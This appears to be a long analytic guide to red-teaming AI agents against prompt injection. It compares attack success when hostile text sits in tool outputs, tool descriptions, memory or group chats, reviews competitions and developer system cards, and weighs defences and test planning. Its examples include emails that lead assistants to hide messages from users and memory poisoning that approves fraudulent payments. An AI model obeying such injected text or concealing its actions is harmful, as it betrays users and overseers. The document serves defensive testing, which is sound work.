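Retesting on a schedule is less reliable than retesting whenever the version changes. The malicious version of postmark-mcp was public for nine days before OSV listed it, so a monthly test on a random day would have had about a 30% chance of falling within that period. But when a tool runs on its maker's computer, the user may have no version number to watch, so a company needs to monitor what the tool does in everyday use as well as retest it.

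When testers check a tool also matters. The imitation database server acted during installation, two of the ClawHub skills acted during ordinary use, and postmark-mcp became harmful only after an update. Testers therefore have to install the tool in an isolated environment, use it for realistic tasks and then update it, checking what data leaves the computer at each stage.

The update mechanism needs its own test. Before Plugin4Shell became public, a tester who only checked that a plugin was pinned would have wrongly concluded that its code could not change. A better test is to offer the agent a harmless plugin that does not match its pin and see whether the agent refuses to install it.

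A company can keep test results valid for longer by blocking updates until its red team has checked them, but this delays security fixes. A company that had frozen Claude Code at a version earlier than 2.1.179 would have kept the flaw that let attackers get around pinning.

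## Does a good result at one entry point hold at another?

A good result at one entry point often does not hold at another. Some models are more vulnerable to hostile text in a tool's output, while others are more vulnerable to the same text in the tool's description. A red team that tests only one entry point may therefore miss a serious weakness or recommend the wrong model.

Most published attacks cannot show how much the entry point matters, because researchers write one attack for emails and a different one for tool descriptions. If the attack in the tool description succeeds more often, its wording may be the reason. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues avoided this by putting identical text in both places.

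### The same text in two places

The researchers used AgentDojo's four simulated environments and gave the agent a tool that the attacker controlled. They ran each pair of user task and attacker goal twice, once with the hostile text at the end of the tool's output and once at the end of the tool's description. Both runs used the same set of tools and the same program to judge success. The experiment covered 13 models and 6,830 runs.

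On average, the attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through outputs and 31.5% through descriptions, so neither entry point was much more dangerous. But individual models differed widely. The table shows six of them, with success rates averaged over the four environments.

| Model | Success through outputs | Success through descriptions | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 65.8 points |
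| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% | 29.4 points |
| Mistral-Small | 32.0% | 33.7% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% | 1.4 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 0 |

The *underestimation error* is the amount by which a test of outputs alone would understate a model's risk. To calculate it, the researchers take the higher of the two success rates, which they call the *worst-surface risk* ("surface" is their word for an entry point), and subtract the rate through outputs. For Gemini-3-Flash:

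74.6 − 8.8 = 65.8 percentage points

GPT-4.1 has the opposite pattern. Its higher rate is through outputs, so its error is 54.9 − 54.9 = 0. An error of zero means only that a test of outputs would have found the model's greater weakness, not that the model is safe.

Mistral-Small's error is larger than the gap between its two averages because the researchers picked the higher rate separately in each environment. The model was more vulnerable through outputs in Slack and through descriptions in the other three environments.

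### Which model is safer?

Suppose a company is choosing between Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 for its office assistant. Gemini-3-Flash does better in a test with hostile tool outputs, but GPT-4.1 does better in a test with hostile tool descriptions. Sakib and colleagues call this a *ranking inversion*, meaning that two models swap ranks when the tester changes the entry point.

Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and 35 of those pairs (44.9%) changed order between outputs and descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on outputs was almost useless for predicting its rank on descriptions. The share of pairs that changed order ranged from 38.5% in the travel environment to 57.7% in Workspace.

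Some inversions matter less than others. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small count as an inverted pair even though their success rates through outputs were less than half a percentage point apart. A company that tested only outputs would have had no good reason to prefer either model, so the inversion would not have changed its choice.

### The typical model and the exceptions

The underestimation error averaged 9.1 points across the 13 models, but the median was 1.4 points, and five models had no error. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 account for about four-fifths of the total error. Without them, the average falls to 2.1 points.

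For most of these models, testing only outputs would have given a fairly accurate estimate of the higher risk. The exceptions were Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the two models that looked safest in the output tests. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through outputs. If a company had rejected every model with an attack success rate above 10% through outputs, only these two would have passed, but both far exceeded that limit through descriptions.

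One possible explanation is that developers train newer models against hostile tool outputs, where the best-known benchmarks place their attacks. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Predicting the weaker entry point

A red team may be able to use earlier tests to predict which entry point is riskier for a model. Sakib and colleagues found the riskier entry point for each model in three environments and used it to predict the riskier one in the fourth. Of the 52 predictions, 40 (76.9%) were correct.

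That result is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing that outputs were the weaker entry point would have been correct in 34 of the 52 cases (65%), counting ties as correct, according to the study's detailed figures. The predictions were right in every environment for seven models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1, which had the same weaker entry point throughout. They were wrong in every environment for Qwen3-32B, whose weaker entry point varied with the tasks.

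The researchers also calculated how much of the risk each testing strategy would find. Testing only outputs gave an average attack success rate of 37.5%. Testing the predicted entry point gave 44.0%, and testing both and keeping the higher rate gave 46.5%. The gain from prediction is uncertain because the study covered only 13 models, and the 95% confidence interval is from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 18.2.

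When the researchers used results from other developers' models to choose an entry point for an unfamiliar model, the average success rate was 30.5%, lower than from testing outputs alone. Trying both entry points on just five pairs of task and goal gave 44.1%.

### Defences that cover one entry point

A defence can also look better or worse depending on where the tester places the attack. Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defences with three models in the banking environment. The first repeats the user's request to the model. The second, called spotlighting, marks outside data to distinguish it from instructions. The third, a tool filter, checks the tools' descriptions and removes some tools before the model sees them.

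| Defence | Success through outputs | Success through descriptions | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request helped against hostile outputs but not against hostile descriptions. According to the paper, the same was true of spotlighting, but its figures show that spotlighting lowered the success rate of attacks through outputs by only 0.7 points, so it hardly worked at either entry point. The tool filter stopped every attack at both, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. To find these weaknesses, a tester would have to measure both attack success at each entry point and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

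In *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026), four defensive setups, including spotlighting, stopped none of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat when the hostile text arrived in a tool's output, although each combination had only eight runs. Wang attributes this to the defences guarding entry points other than the one under attack. That explanation fits a filter that checked what the agent wrote to memory, but not spotlighting, which marked the tool outputs where the hostile text arrived.

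Some defences have had little testing against poisoned descriptions. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that these attacks made up less than 1.58% of the dataset for an earlier MCP defence. A defence could misjudge all of them and still be right on more than 98% of the dataset. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) reports that most existing defences look for openly malicious instructions, so they give limited protection against descriptions that contain none.

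### How far the experiment reaches

Sakib and colleagues used a single attack text and changed only the attacker's goal. The text presented that goal as a requirement for using the tool, which may sound more natural in the tool's description than in its output. Identical wording makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a real attacker would adapt the wording to each entry point, which might change the gaps between models.

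The researchers checked whether the result depended on a particular phrase by testing shorter versions of the attack text in descriptions, using models that were especially vulnerable there. The full text succeeded 42.2% of the time, versions with one part missing 46.7% to 58.3%, and the bare instruction 21.7%. No single phrase was essential, but these were all variants of one attack. The differences between models varied even more with the attacker's goal than with the entry point.

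A low success rate for attacks delivered through tool outputs may not always mean that the agent resisted them, because an agent that never called the attacker's tool would pass the test without receiving the attack.

Some of the differences in rank between models may also reflect the choice of cases, because five models were tested on 403 cases at each entry point and the other eight on only 175. This does not affect the comparison of one model's two success rates, since each model was tested on the same cases at both entry points.

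AgentDojo's tools are also simulated, so the researchers repeated the comparison outside it with four models and four simple scenarios. Gemini-3-Flash was again far weaker through descriptions, where every attack succeeded, than through outputs, where none did. GPT-4.1 was again weaker through outputs. Llama-3.3-70B had also been weaker through outputs in AgentDojo, but here attacks succeeded 25% of the time through outputs and 75% through descriptions. Each rate comes from only five repetitions of the four scenarios. Even so, Llama's reversal suggests that the weaker entry point can depend on the agent's software and tasks as well as on the model.

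### Beyond outputs and descriptions

An agent has more than two entry points. Shaikh and Montaruli distinguish a tool's main description from the descriptions of its inputs, which the model uses to fill in the details of a call. In their test, 26 of the 45 scenarios targeted the main description, so their average success rate mostly reflects that entry point.

Memory is another entry point. Wang tracked each piece of hostile text with a unique marker and confirmed that all five models in the study received the text every time. The attack failed in all 24 runs in which DeepSeek Chat read hostile text planted in its memory, but succeeded in all eight in which the text arrived in a tool's output. Wang suggests that DeepSeek Chat trusts stored records less than new tool outputs. But that doesn't easily explain why the attack also succeeded in all eight runs in which one agent saved notes on a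 hostile page to memory and a second agent read them.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested seven entry points on a working installation of OpenClaw, with real email and chat accounts set up for the tests. The entry points were email, local files, code repositories, public posts on GitHub's Gist service, and group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. They ran 169 attacks against each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

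All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded, whichever model the agent used. Attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 10.7% of the time, or 18 times out of 169, so only three of the other 154 attacks succeeded. Three of the seven entry points were group chats, so if each entry point counted equally, the same model's rate would be at least 43%. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on how many attacks the testers run at each entry point.

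LivePI's results come from a more realistic system than AgentDojo's, but they do not isolate the effect of the entry point, because the attack techniques also differed. In the group chats, a stranger directly asked the agent to take the harmful action. In emails and files, the researchers used ten other techniques, such as placing the harmful step at the end of an ordinary task list. Zhao and colleagues also note that an agent's software may pass outside content to the model in a role meant for instructions, which would make a group message harder to resist.

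PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers newer models and longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It reports results by entry point, industry and attacker's goal. PromptArmor is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable. It built the test by adding attacks to tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and based those attacks on methods its own researchers had found.

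The attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the first 21 models. Rates for all models on the leaderboard ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. These rates are useful for comparing models on PromptArmor's mix of attacks, but the ranking could differ for a company whose agent has different entry points. FrontierBreach's tasks and attacks also vary from case to case, so a difference between two entry points could have other causes. The experiment by Sakib and colleagues is better evidence that the entry point itself matters, though FrontierBreach better shows how current models perform in realistic work.

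Developers' own tests are even harder to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published prompt injection results for four surfaces, while OpenAI published them for only one, the connectors that link its models to other services.

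## How well do current agents resist attack?

Agents have become much harder to hijack since 2025, but a success rate means little unless you know who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attackers had and what protected the model. For example, Anthropic reported in a single document that about one attack in a thousand succeeded in one test of Claude Fable 5.1, its model from September 2026, and almost one in ten succeeded in another.

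### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, or slightly over 3%. In 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting results on the benchmark that grew out of this work because several Claude releases in a row had scored at or near the maximum, so the results no longer showed which was better.

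*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with the UK and US government institutes and several of the developers whose models were attacked. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

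To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile marketing email is designed to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked what the agent had done, and a language model judged whether the final reply showed any sign of the attack.

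The published rates count only attacks that the agent also concealed, so they are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5's reply passed only about a quarter of the time, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. A company that worries more about harm, such as deleted files, than about concealment would want the higher rate.

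The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all attempts, including those never submitted, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. The overall rate in the 2025 competition was close to 3.2%, but that isn't evidence that agents' resistance to attack hadn't changed, because the models, the scenarios and the definition of success were all different.

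Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They kept finding successful attacks on every model at a roughly steady pace, which suggests that they were not running out of attacks that worked.

The rules favoured the attackers. Participants knew exactly which action they had to cause, could see which tools the agent had already used, and could read the conversation before writing their text. A stranger emailing an AI office assistant would have to guess most of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks work.

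That description needs qualifying, because the rules also limited attackers to one piece of text, required them to hide what they had done, and prevented them from responding to the agent partway through. Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker persists over several turns. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% in longer conversations. Those attacks came from the user, so the figures do not transfer directly to injections in email.

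### Attacks that work on more than one model

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

One family of near-identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, so an attacker may need to know little about which model a company uses. The experiment probably overstates somewhat how well attacks transfer between models, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next.

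How much a red team learns from an attack depends on which models the attack has already beaten. A collection of attacks that worked on weak models will have a low success rate on a strong one, which looks reassuring but reveals very little. Attacks that have beaten a strong model make much better tests, but they are rarer and more dangerous to publish. Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the commercial models. They gave the full set to the British and American institutes.

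Across all the models, general ability correlated only weakly with vulnerability to attack, and the correlation could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for example, had almost the same score on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer seemed to matter more, with the Claude and GPT models generally more resistant than the rest.

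### Developers' results in 2026

The competition tested models from 2025, mostly with their reasoning switched off. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures for newer models, with separate results for coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. Several of these tests use Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan that learns which attacks work.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports the sharpest contrast between two types of agent. Shade never succeeded against the coding agent, even with 200 attempts at each goal. Against the computer-use agent, with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before responding) and no added safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards reduced these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%.

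The computer-use test used a different attacker from the coding test, which may explain part of the gap, though computer use may well be harder to defend. Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker for computer use because the previous one had stopped succeeding against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. A stronger attacker might also have succeeded in the coding test, where the success rate was zero. Anthropic expects lower rates in real computer use because the test scenarios were simplified and the agent could always find the injection.

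Claude Opus 5, released later in the year, did much better. Gray Swan tested it in 28 new scenarios, using 1,130 attacks chosen because they had worked on many models. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. With a single attempt, the figures were 0.2% and 0.5%.

The same benchmark allows a rare comparison between developers. Within 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, it was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without added safeguards and the others as their makers offered them to the public, which may have included some protection. If so, the gap between the underlying models is larger than these results suggest. However, Gray Swan shares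 attacks from its competitions with the developers they targeted, and a developer that trains on them could improve more on this benchmark than against unfamiliar attacks.

In coding, 0.56% of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 succeeded with thinking on, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5's rate in computer use was almost the same as its coding rate, at 0.54%. The wide gap between coding and computer use in February was therefore not permanent, and a red team cannot assume that one type of agent is always weaker.

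#### When another model answers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how a safeguard against one danger can increase another. Fable 5.1 did very well on an enlarged version of Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. But in Shade's coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attack succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

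This was mostly because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered most of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology, and these can pass a request to Opus 4.8. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests, and no attacks in those succeeded.

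The 369 requests are weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is safe in coding. The classifiers had let them through, so they were not a random sample and may have contained milder attacks. On this kind of task, a customer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would often have received Opus 4.8's resistance instead. A red team needs to record both the model the company selected and the model that handled each request.

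Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 already have successors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the detailed rates for Fable 5.1 describe the previous version.

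Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single injection score, based on known attacks, and no figure for repeated attempts. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Where results are missing, customers must rely on outside tests or their own red team, though a missing result is not evidence of weakness.

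### Why the figures do not fit in one table

Ranking all these agents by attack success rate would be misleading, as the next table shows. Each row gives two published results for the same model doing the same type of work. The 1.1% rate comes from Dziemian and colleagues, and all the other rates come from Anthropic.

| Model and test | One result | Another result | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
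| Opus 4.5, computer use, no extended thinking | 1.1% of attempts | 35.4% with one attempt | Competitors who also had to hide the attack; an automated attacker optimised against Claude |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no extended thinking | 7.1% within 200 attempts | 85.7% within 200 attempts | A stronger automated attacker |
| Opus 5, coding, with thinking | 0.56% of attempts | 2.68% of attempts | In the second test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of requests |
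| Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts | 4.8% within 15 attempts | Nine more scenarios, about 670 more attacks, and some answers from an older model |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 0.3% within 15 attempts | 9.26% of attempts | Different attacks, and more answers from Opus 4.8 |

In the first row, Shade's attacks succeeded about 30 times as often as the competition's against the same model, even though the competition's rates were supposed to be an upper bound. The competition's 1.1% was therefore far below the worst case for computer use.

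#### Attempts

Attack success can be measured for single attempts, for repeated attempts, or as the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The last measure can make the same results look far more alarming. When Shade made 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 in coding, about 45 succeeded (0.56%), but those successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third.

Tests also differ in whether they count attacks that the agent never sees. In February, Anthropic counted only injections that had appeared in front of the model in its browser results. A test that counted unseen injections as failed attacks would give a lower attack success rate for the same agent.

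#### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has practised on the test scenarios will do better than one who uses a fixed list of attacks. For example, CAISI raised its success rate from 11% to 81% by developing new attacks. Shade had this advantage in Anthropic's coding tests because it had trained on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked. But it trained against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic says Gray Swan then ran it unchanged against the latest ones.

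This probably makes new models look more resistant than they are. Attacks developed on a weaker model often fail on a stronger one, as the competition showed, so some of the improvement from one Claude release to the next may only mean that Shade's attacks were out of date. An attacker who trained on the new model itself could find weaknesses that its predecessors did not have.

#### Safeguards and settings

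Some results are for a bare model, and others are for a finished product with filters around it. The product results are more useful to a company that buys the product, while a company that builds its own agent needs results for the bare model. A small change in settings can also affect the results. Gray Swan discovered that some of its runs for Anthropic labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because the default had changed. Anthropic corrected the figures in September, and the rate for Opus 5 in coding without thinking rose from 0.41% to 3.61%, though the corrected test also sent some requests to Opus 4.8.

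#### Scenarios

An attack success rate covers only the entry points and harms in the tested scenarios, and two models can swap ranks when the entry point changes. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use, so its overall rate depended on the mix of scenarios.

Comparisons are much safer within one test. The drop from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is meaningful because both models faced the same attacks under the same conditions. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with a rate from another company's document doesn't support a similar claim.

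### Is browser injection nearly solved?

Browsing is one of the riskiest things an agent does, since anyone can publish a web page. The most optimistic claims about agents' resistance to attack are also about browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software.

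Anthropic ran this test in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, using attacks by professional red-teamers. Each scenario had ten attempts. The strongest protection, auto mode, combines probes that inspect incoming content for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. The table gives the results with thinking turned on.

| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without safeguards | Successful attempts with auto mode | Scenarios with a success, with auto mode |
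|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The results give good reason for optimism. Even without added safeguards, Opus 5 resisted far more attacks than Opus 4.8, and auto mode stopped nearly everything that got past the models. The attackers were professionals, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. Real attackers would also know less about their target and would risk detection with each attempt.

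However, the zero is a result for the model and its safeguards together. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 followed injected instructions almost as often as Opus 4.8, but it also scored zero with auto mode on. A company that builds its own browser agent on one of these models, without equivalent protection, would get results closer to those on the left side of the table. Cowork always runs the probes, so users who have not turned on auto mode fall somewhere in between. Anthropic did not include that case in the test.

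The browser results also don't include how often auto mode blocks harmless actions, which a buyer would need to know.

A sample of 129 scenarios cannot establish that a rate is zero. Suppose auto mode really failed in 2.3% of scenarios like these. The chance of seeing no failures in 129 would be:

(1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05

So Anthropic's result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. That limit applies only to attacks similar to the ones in the test, and a determined attacker would look for new kinds.

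The age of the attacks is also a problem. Anthropic explains in its September document that its browser attacks came from testing Claude Opus 4.7 and that it then applied them to newer models. If Opus 5 faced the same set, its low rate without safeguards may be partly because nobody had developed those attacks against it. An attacker who worked with auto mode switched on, and kept the attempts that got through, would be a harder test of the safeguards.

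Browser injection has looked nearly solved before. Anthropic reported that in an early test, an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. By February 2026, only 0.29% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6, even without safeguards. The newer attacks then succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, a later model. Opus 4.8 might have been worse at resisting attacks than Opus 4.6, but the change of attacks more likely explains the hundredfold increase.

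The safeguards held up much better than the model alone. With safeguards on, the attack success rate was 0.08% for Opus 4.6 in February and 0.08% for Opus 4.8 against the newer attacks. The two sets of safeguards were not identical, but this is better evidence for the optimistic view than any single 0% result, because the protection kept working when the attacks improved.

Some evidence from outside Anthropic's tests also suggests that a test that finds no successful attacks can miss vulnerabilities. In August 2026, a researcher's targeted attempts succeeded where a commissioned test had found no successes, though the researcher's sample was small.

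Part of the dispute is about what "solved" means. Security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in August by Willison (2025), wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. A low attack success rate does not refute either statement, because both concern a guarantee like the one programmers can get against SQL injection, and Anthropic's results do not provide one.

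A low attack success rate may be good enough for many uses, but less so when an attacker can reach many assistants at once. Anthropic observes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If an attack worked once in a thousand tries and reached 10,000 assistants, it would hijack about ten of them. An attacker would also pick their best attack, not an average one. The harm would depend on what the hijacked assistants did, from writing misleading summaries, which would be a nuisance, to making fraudulent payments, which could be expensive.

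A live test would provide stronger evidence than another fixed set of scenarios. Anthropic has previously paid outsiders to attack its latest model directly, and it was still setting up such a programme for Opus 5 when it published that model's results. The claim that browser injection is nearly solved would be much more convincing if many skilled people, free to adapt their methods, found almost no successful attacks on the finished product with auto mode on.

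## How do red teams decide what to test when they cannot test everything?

Red teams list what an agent can read and do, compare the list with known threats, and start with the combinations that could cause the most harm. Simulated tools and automated attackers let teams run many more tests, but people still have to decide which harms to look for.

### Listing what the agent can reach

Testers record who can write to each data source. For each tool, they record what it can change, whose authority it uses and whether anyone can undo its effects. The office assistant has five entry points: incoming mail, shared files, calendar invitations, and the calendar tool's description and output. It can respond by answering the employee, sending mail or changing her calendar. Five entry points and three responses make 15 combinations, each of which can arise in many tasks.

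A list of an agent's data sources and tools is never quite complete. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) points out that developers of ordinary software name its components and check them before release, but an agent picks up documents and often chooses tools while it is running. A file that a partner shares in the morning could affect the agent's answers that afternoon. Testers therefore also need logs of what the agent has used, and they have to update the list when a third-party tool changes.

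### OWASP's ten categories

A published list of threats can remind testers of risks they would otherwise overlook. OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, companies and other contributors worked on it, and the reviewers included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The table applies each category to the office assistant.

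| OWASP category | What goes wrong | What to check on the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Outside text replaces the user's goal | Whether a hostile email can turn a request for a summary into an outgoing message |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Whether a vague request to tidy the calendar deletes meetings the employee needs |
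| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses authority it should not have for the task | Whether a colleague can get it to reveal a file that only the employee may open |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component is hostile or altered | Whether a changed calendar tool description triggers a new request for approval |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Whether anything in an attachment can run as a program |
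| Memory and context poisoning | False information stays in the agent's memory or documents | Whether a false claim in one email affects answers a week later |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other | Whether an impostor can pose as the calendar company's own agent, if it has one |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected systems | Whether one wrong meeting time leads to wrong invitations and emails |
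| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent made it look safe | Whether it claims to have checked a supplier's bank details when it has not |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | Whether it takes actions nobody requested or hides a mistake |

Some risk categories have more evidence than others. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives a real case for six of its ten categories, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack, but none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced trust.

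The categories also overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the attack on GitHub's MCP server as a supply chain vulnerability, but it could equally count as goal hijack, because the tool was genuine and the hostile text came from a stranger. Testers can use the categories to think of tests, but they learn little from counting the findings in each one.

Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) illustrates the problem. The consultancy built a small travel assistant for Cornwall, in England, and had the security company DeepKeep attack it. DeepKeep's nine findings fell into six of OWASP's ten categories, and four were tool misuse. But two of those four were the same kind of failure, in which the assistant added a column to the hotel database. DeepKeep reported no supply chain findings, which is weak evidence that the supply chain was safe, because the testers had access only to the assistant's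 public interface.

### Ranking the combinations

A company cannot learn from a general list which risks matter most for its own agent. Testers have to estimate how much harm each combination could do, how hard that harm would be to undo and how many people could cause it. The next table shows an invented ranking of five of the office assistant's 15 combinations.

| Entry point | Action | Who could attack | Possible harm | Priority |
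|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Sending mail | Anyone who knows her address | Confidential files leave the company | Highest |
| Calendar tool's description | Sending mail | The tool's maker, or someone who breaks into its systems | Confidential files leave the company, whatever the task | High |
| Shared files | Sending mail | Colleagues and outside partners | Confidential files leave the company | High |
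| Shared files | Answering the employee | Colleagues and outside partners | She receives a false answer | Medium |
| Calendar invitations | Changing the calendar | Anyone who can invite her | She misses a meeting | Low |

The ranking depends on the employee's job. In an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), someone plants false information in an assistant's memory. The assistant then assures a finance worker that a fraudulent supplier payment meets company policy, and the worker approves it. If the office assistant's user approves payments, false answers belong near the top of the ranking.

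Published tests can help red teams estimate how likely an attack is to work. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* found that agents were most vulnerable when the harm came from a series of ordinary-looking steps, as in data theft, and most resistant when the attack required them to write something plainly forbidden. A team with little time should therefore probably spend less of it on offensive replies, which were the main concern in early tests of standalone models.

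Low-ranked combinations still need a few tests, because the ranking is partly guesswork. Suppose a team can do 200 runs and uses 150 on the top three combinations. That leaves about four runs for each of the other 12. If an attack works half the time, four independent runs have a 94% chance of at least one success. If it works one time in ten, the chance is only 34%. A few runs will therefore usually reveal an attack that works often, but they can't rule out one that works less often.

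### Simulated and live tools

Testers also have to choose between connecting the agent to real services and building imitations.

| | Simulated tools | Live tools |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The imitation may lack features or faults of the real service | The agent meets the service its users will meet |
| Cost | Expensive to build, cheap to rerun | Little to build, but each run needs test accounts, supervision and cleaning up |
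| Repeatability | Testers can restore the same starting state | Content and software may change between runs |
| Danger to others | Low, if the isolation works | Real people may receive messages or lose data or money |

DTap, published in May 2026, provides more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, including imitations of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Each has a working interface and database, and its MCP tools have the same names, descriptions, inputs and output formats as the official tools or widely used community versions. This should help results carry over to the real services, although an imitation can match a service's interface and still behave differently.

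Before each test, a script fills the environment with believable data, such as a user's emails. Testers can reset the environment to any saved state, and the same action always has the same effect. They can therefore give two agents the same test or replay a failure to investigate it.

Like AgentDojo, DTap uses the final state of the environment to determine whether an attack succeeded. For a data theft task, the checking program might check whether the data reached the attacker's account, and for a payment task, whether the imitation PayPal processed the transaction. An attack counts as successful only if it fully achieves its goal. This check could miss harm that the agent reversed before the end, such as making a private file public for a minute, but DTap keeps intermediate states that testers can inspect for such harm.

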